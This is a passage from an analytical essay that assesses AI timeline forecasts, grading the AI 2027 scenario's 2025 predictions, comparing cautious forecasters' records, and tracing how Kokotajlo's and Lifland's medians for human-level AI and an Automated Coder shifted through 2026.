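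Something similar may have happened in November 2026. Zvi's *AI #196* (2026) mentions a stock market fall large enough for President Trump to intervene, in the same weeks as a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by Claude and Levent Alpöge. This is one commentator's brief account. Neither event shows how close AI is to automating research, but together they illustrate that market prices and AI results can move in opposite directions within a month.

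A long fall in investment would still slow progress, and by more than the loss of new chips alone suggests, because steady software progress needs ever more research effort. Suppose λ and β are both 1 in Jones's equation, software efficiency has been tripling every year, and funding then stops growing so that research effort stays constant. Efficiency rises about 2.1-fold in the first year instead of threefold, and 4.3-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. Like weak sales, a funding freeze would therefore slow a long takeoff far more than one that lasts a year. The calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which would make up for some of the lost effort.

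The hype argument is therefore strongest as a claim about money. Someone who expects a crash in 2027 has good reason to expect later dates if automated research is still years away by then. Whether it will be is a separate question, and comparing the forecasters' predictions with what happened is a better way to judge them on it.

### How AI 2027's predictions did

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

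| Category | Prediction | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from about 72% | 74.5% | About 0.2 (2.5 of 13 points) |
| 80% time horizon | A central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead | 1.04, or 0.66 against the graph first published |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
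| Computing power | Continued fast growth | Mostly on schedule | Near 1 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | A rise during 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for the start | 0.17 |

The two figures for the time horizon differ because the published graph contained an error. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly averaged categories, which gives 58% to 66%. They did this because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want one subject to count for almost half the result. The individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%.

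The miss on SWE-bench Verified was less serious than it looks, because the forecast was slightly above the roughly 84% that the benchmark's faulty problems allow. The grade for the valuation forecast also improved quickly. In a later discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario, which has a leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026.

The speed-up of research matters most for a takeoff, and its grade of 17% is easy to misread. Suppose the authors thought AI was making research 10% faster in April 2025 and would make it 20% faster by December, then learned that the true figures were 2% and 12%. The gain during the year would be ten points, as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point it would be only two points, or 20% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo says their grade is low for this reason, because they wrote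 the scenario before METR published its trial showing a slowdown. Lifland's explanation is confusing, since he describes progress as "17% slower", which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's version fits the published grading better. Either way, the authors were badly wrong about how useful AI was in early 2025, and their figure for the end of the year was what Lifland calls "an educated guess".

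Many of the less measurable predictions came true. AI agents appeared but struggled to attract a wide public, while coding agents became useful much faster. But the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project found more misses. As far as the authors knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario. The largest measured error was in the forecast of how much the public cares about AI, which showed no increase in the survey the authors had chosen.

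By July 2026 new data had raised the overall pace to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The change comes from differences in grading as well as faster progress. The authors had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which did badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which mostly did well. They had also begun to grade public and internal research speed-ups separately.

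Lifland and Kokotajlo use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Coding automation arrives in mid-2027 at 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%. These adjustments assume that the rest of the scenario slows by the same proportion, which is doubtful. If AI's speed-up of research is far behind schedule while revenue is ahead, an average of the two isn't a good guide to when a feedback loop will start.

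The fairly good accuracy of *AI 2027* for 2025 is also weak evidence for its predictions about 2027. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in October 2025 that two benchmark predictions for August had nearly come true by the end of September, and concluded that the scenario was only weeks late. Readers objected that one comparison used a revised version of the test and that the other counted a score for which the model had made many parallel attempts. One of them added that even a determined sceptic's forecast would hardly have been further off over so short a period. Another said that his own expectations differed from the scenario only from the start of 2027, when AI takes over most of the research in it. The grading is evidence that the scenario's authors can extend trends for a year or two, but it barely tests their account of the takeoff.

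Aschenbrenner's record is also incomplete. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting advantage, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His predictions of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence were still pending.

### Forecasters who expected less

People who expected slower progress have often done worse on settled questions. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the forecasters expected a score of about 13%, and the best model scored about 50%. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland took part in this kind of forecasting and moved his median forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2050 after he and the crowd "badly underestimated progress".

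The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Four related questions are a small sample, but the results make it hard to justify relying on a cautious panel by default.

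Forecasts of human-level AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can't be graded this way because nobody knows the right date yet. They have nevertheless shifted at least as much as the forecasts in *AI 2027*. Benjamin Todd reported in 2025 that, over four years, Metaculus users' average estimate of the time left had fallen from 50 years to five.

Complicated models have also predicted progress that was too slow. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast compared the computing power needed for human-level AI with several biological quantities. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that Cotra did well on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate compounds to less than a fourfold gain and the second to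 more than a 240-fold gain. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one study of an old image-recognition task, and had said it was the input she was least sure of.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from the start of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by December, but it reached only 81%. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

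### Dates that moved in both directions

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was an even chance of having AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication of *AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
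| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the AI Futures Project had abandoned a confident prediction of human-level AI in 2027. The group objected that it had never been confident, and that the papers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Still, Kokotajlo's median did shift later by about two and a half years over nine months. A small part of that shift was automatic, because each month without human-level AI rules out some of the earliest dates. The larger part came from corrections to the models, the results of METR's trial with programmers, and slower progress than in the scenario.

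In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The April change followed METR's enlarged test suite and strong results from new models. But Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The AI Futures Project explains that he did this because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut equals 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, it accounts for about six months of his eighteen-month revision in April.

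In August the group added a method that does not need an estimate of the required horizon. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, the rise would take 33 months and the date would be in 2029.

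Kokotajlo's three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date in the full model, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The group tried not to look at the results before choosing values, but admits that it may have picked ones that confirmed what it already believed. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his values.

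Frequent changes to a forecast aren't a fault in themselves, since someone who learns a lot in a year should update, and a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. The authors have moved their dates later as well as earlier, which is some evidence against the charge that they only ever find reasons for alarm. The size of the changes relative to the stated uncertainty is less reassuring. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030, only a little over three years, although his median had moved by about two years since January. Lifland's interval, from June 2027 to October 2070, leaves much more room for error.

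Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic that was very unlikely under the group's model, and Lifland and colleagues moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. A single surprise of that size could be bad luck, or METR's estimate could be too high. But the surprise followed two-year shifts in each direction, which suggests that the models convert new evidence into dates consistently but include too little uncertainty about whether their own structure is right. Kokotajlo's narrow intervals in particular should probably be wider on both sides, leaving a substantial chance that research is automated in 2027 and another that it takes until well into the 2030s.
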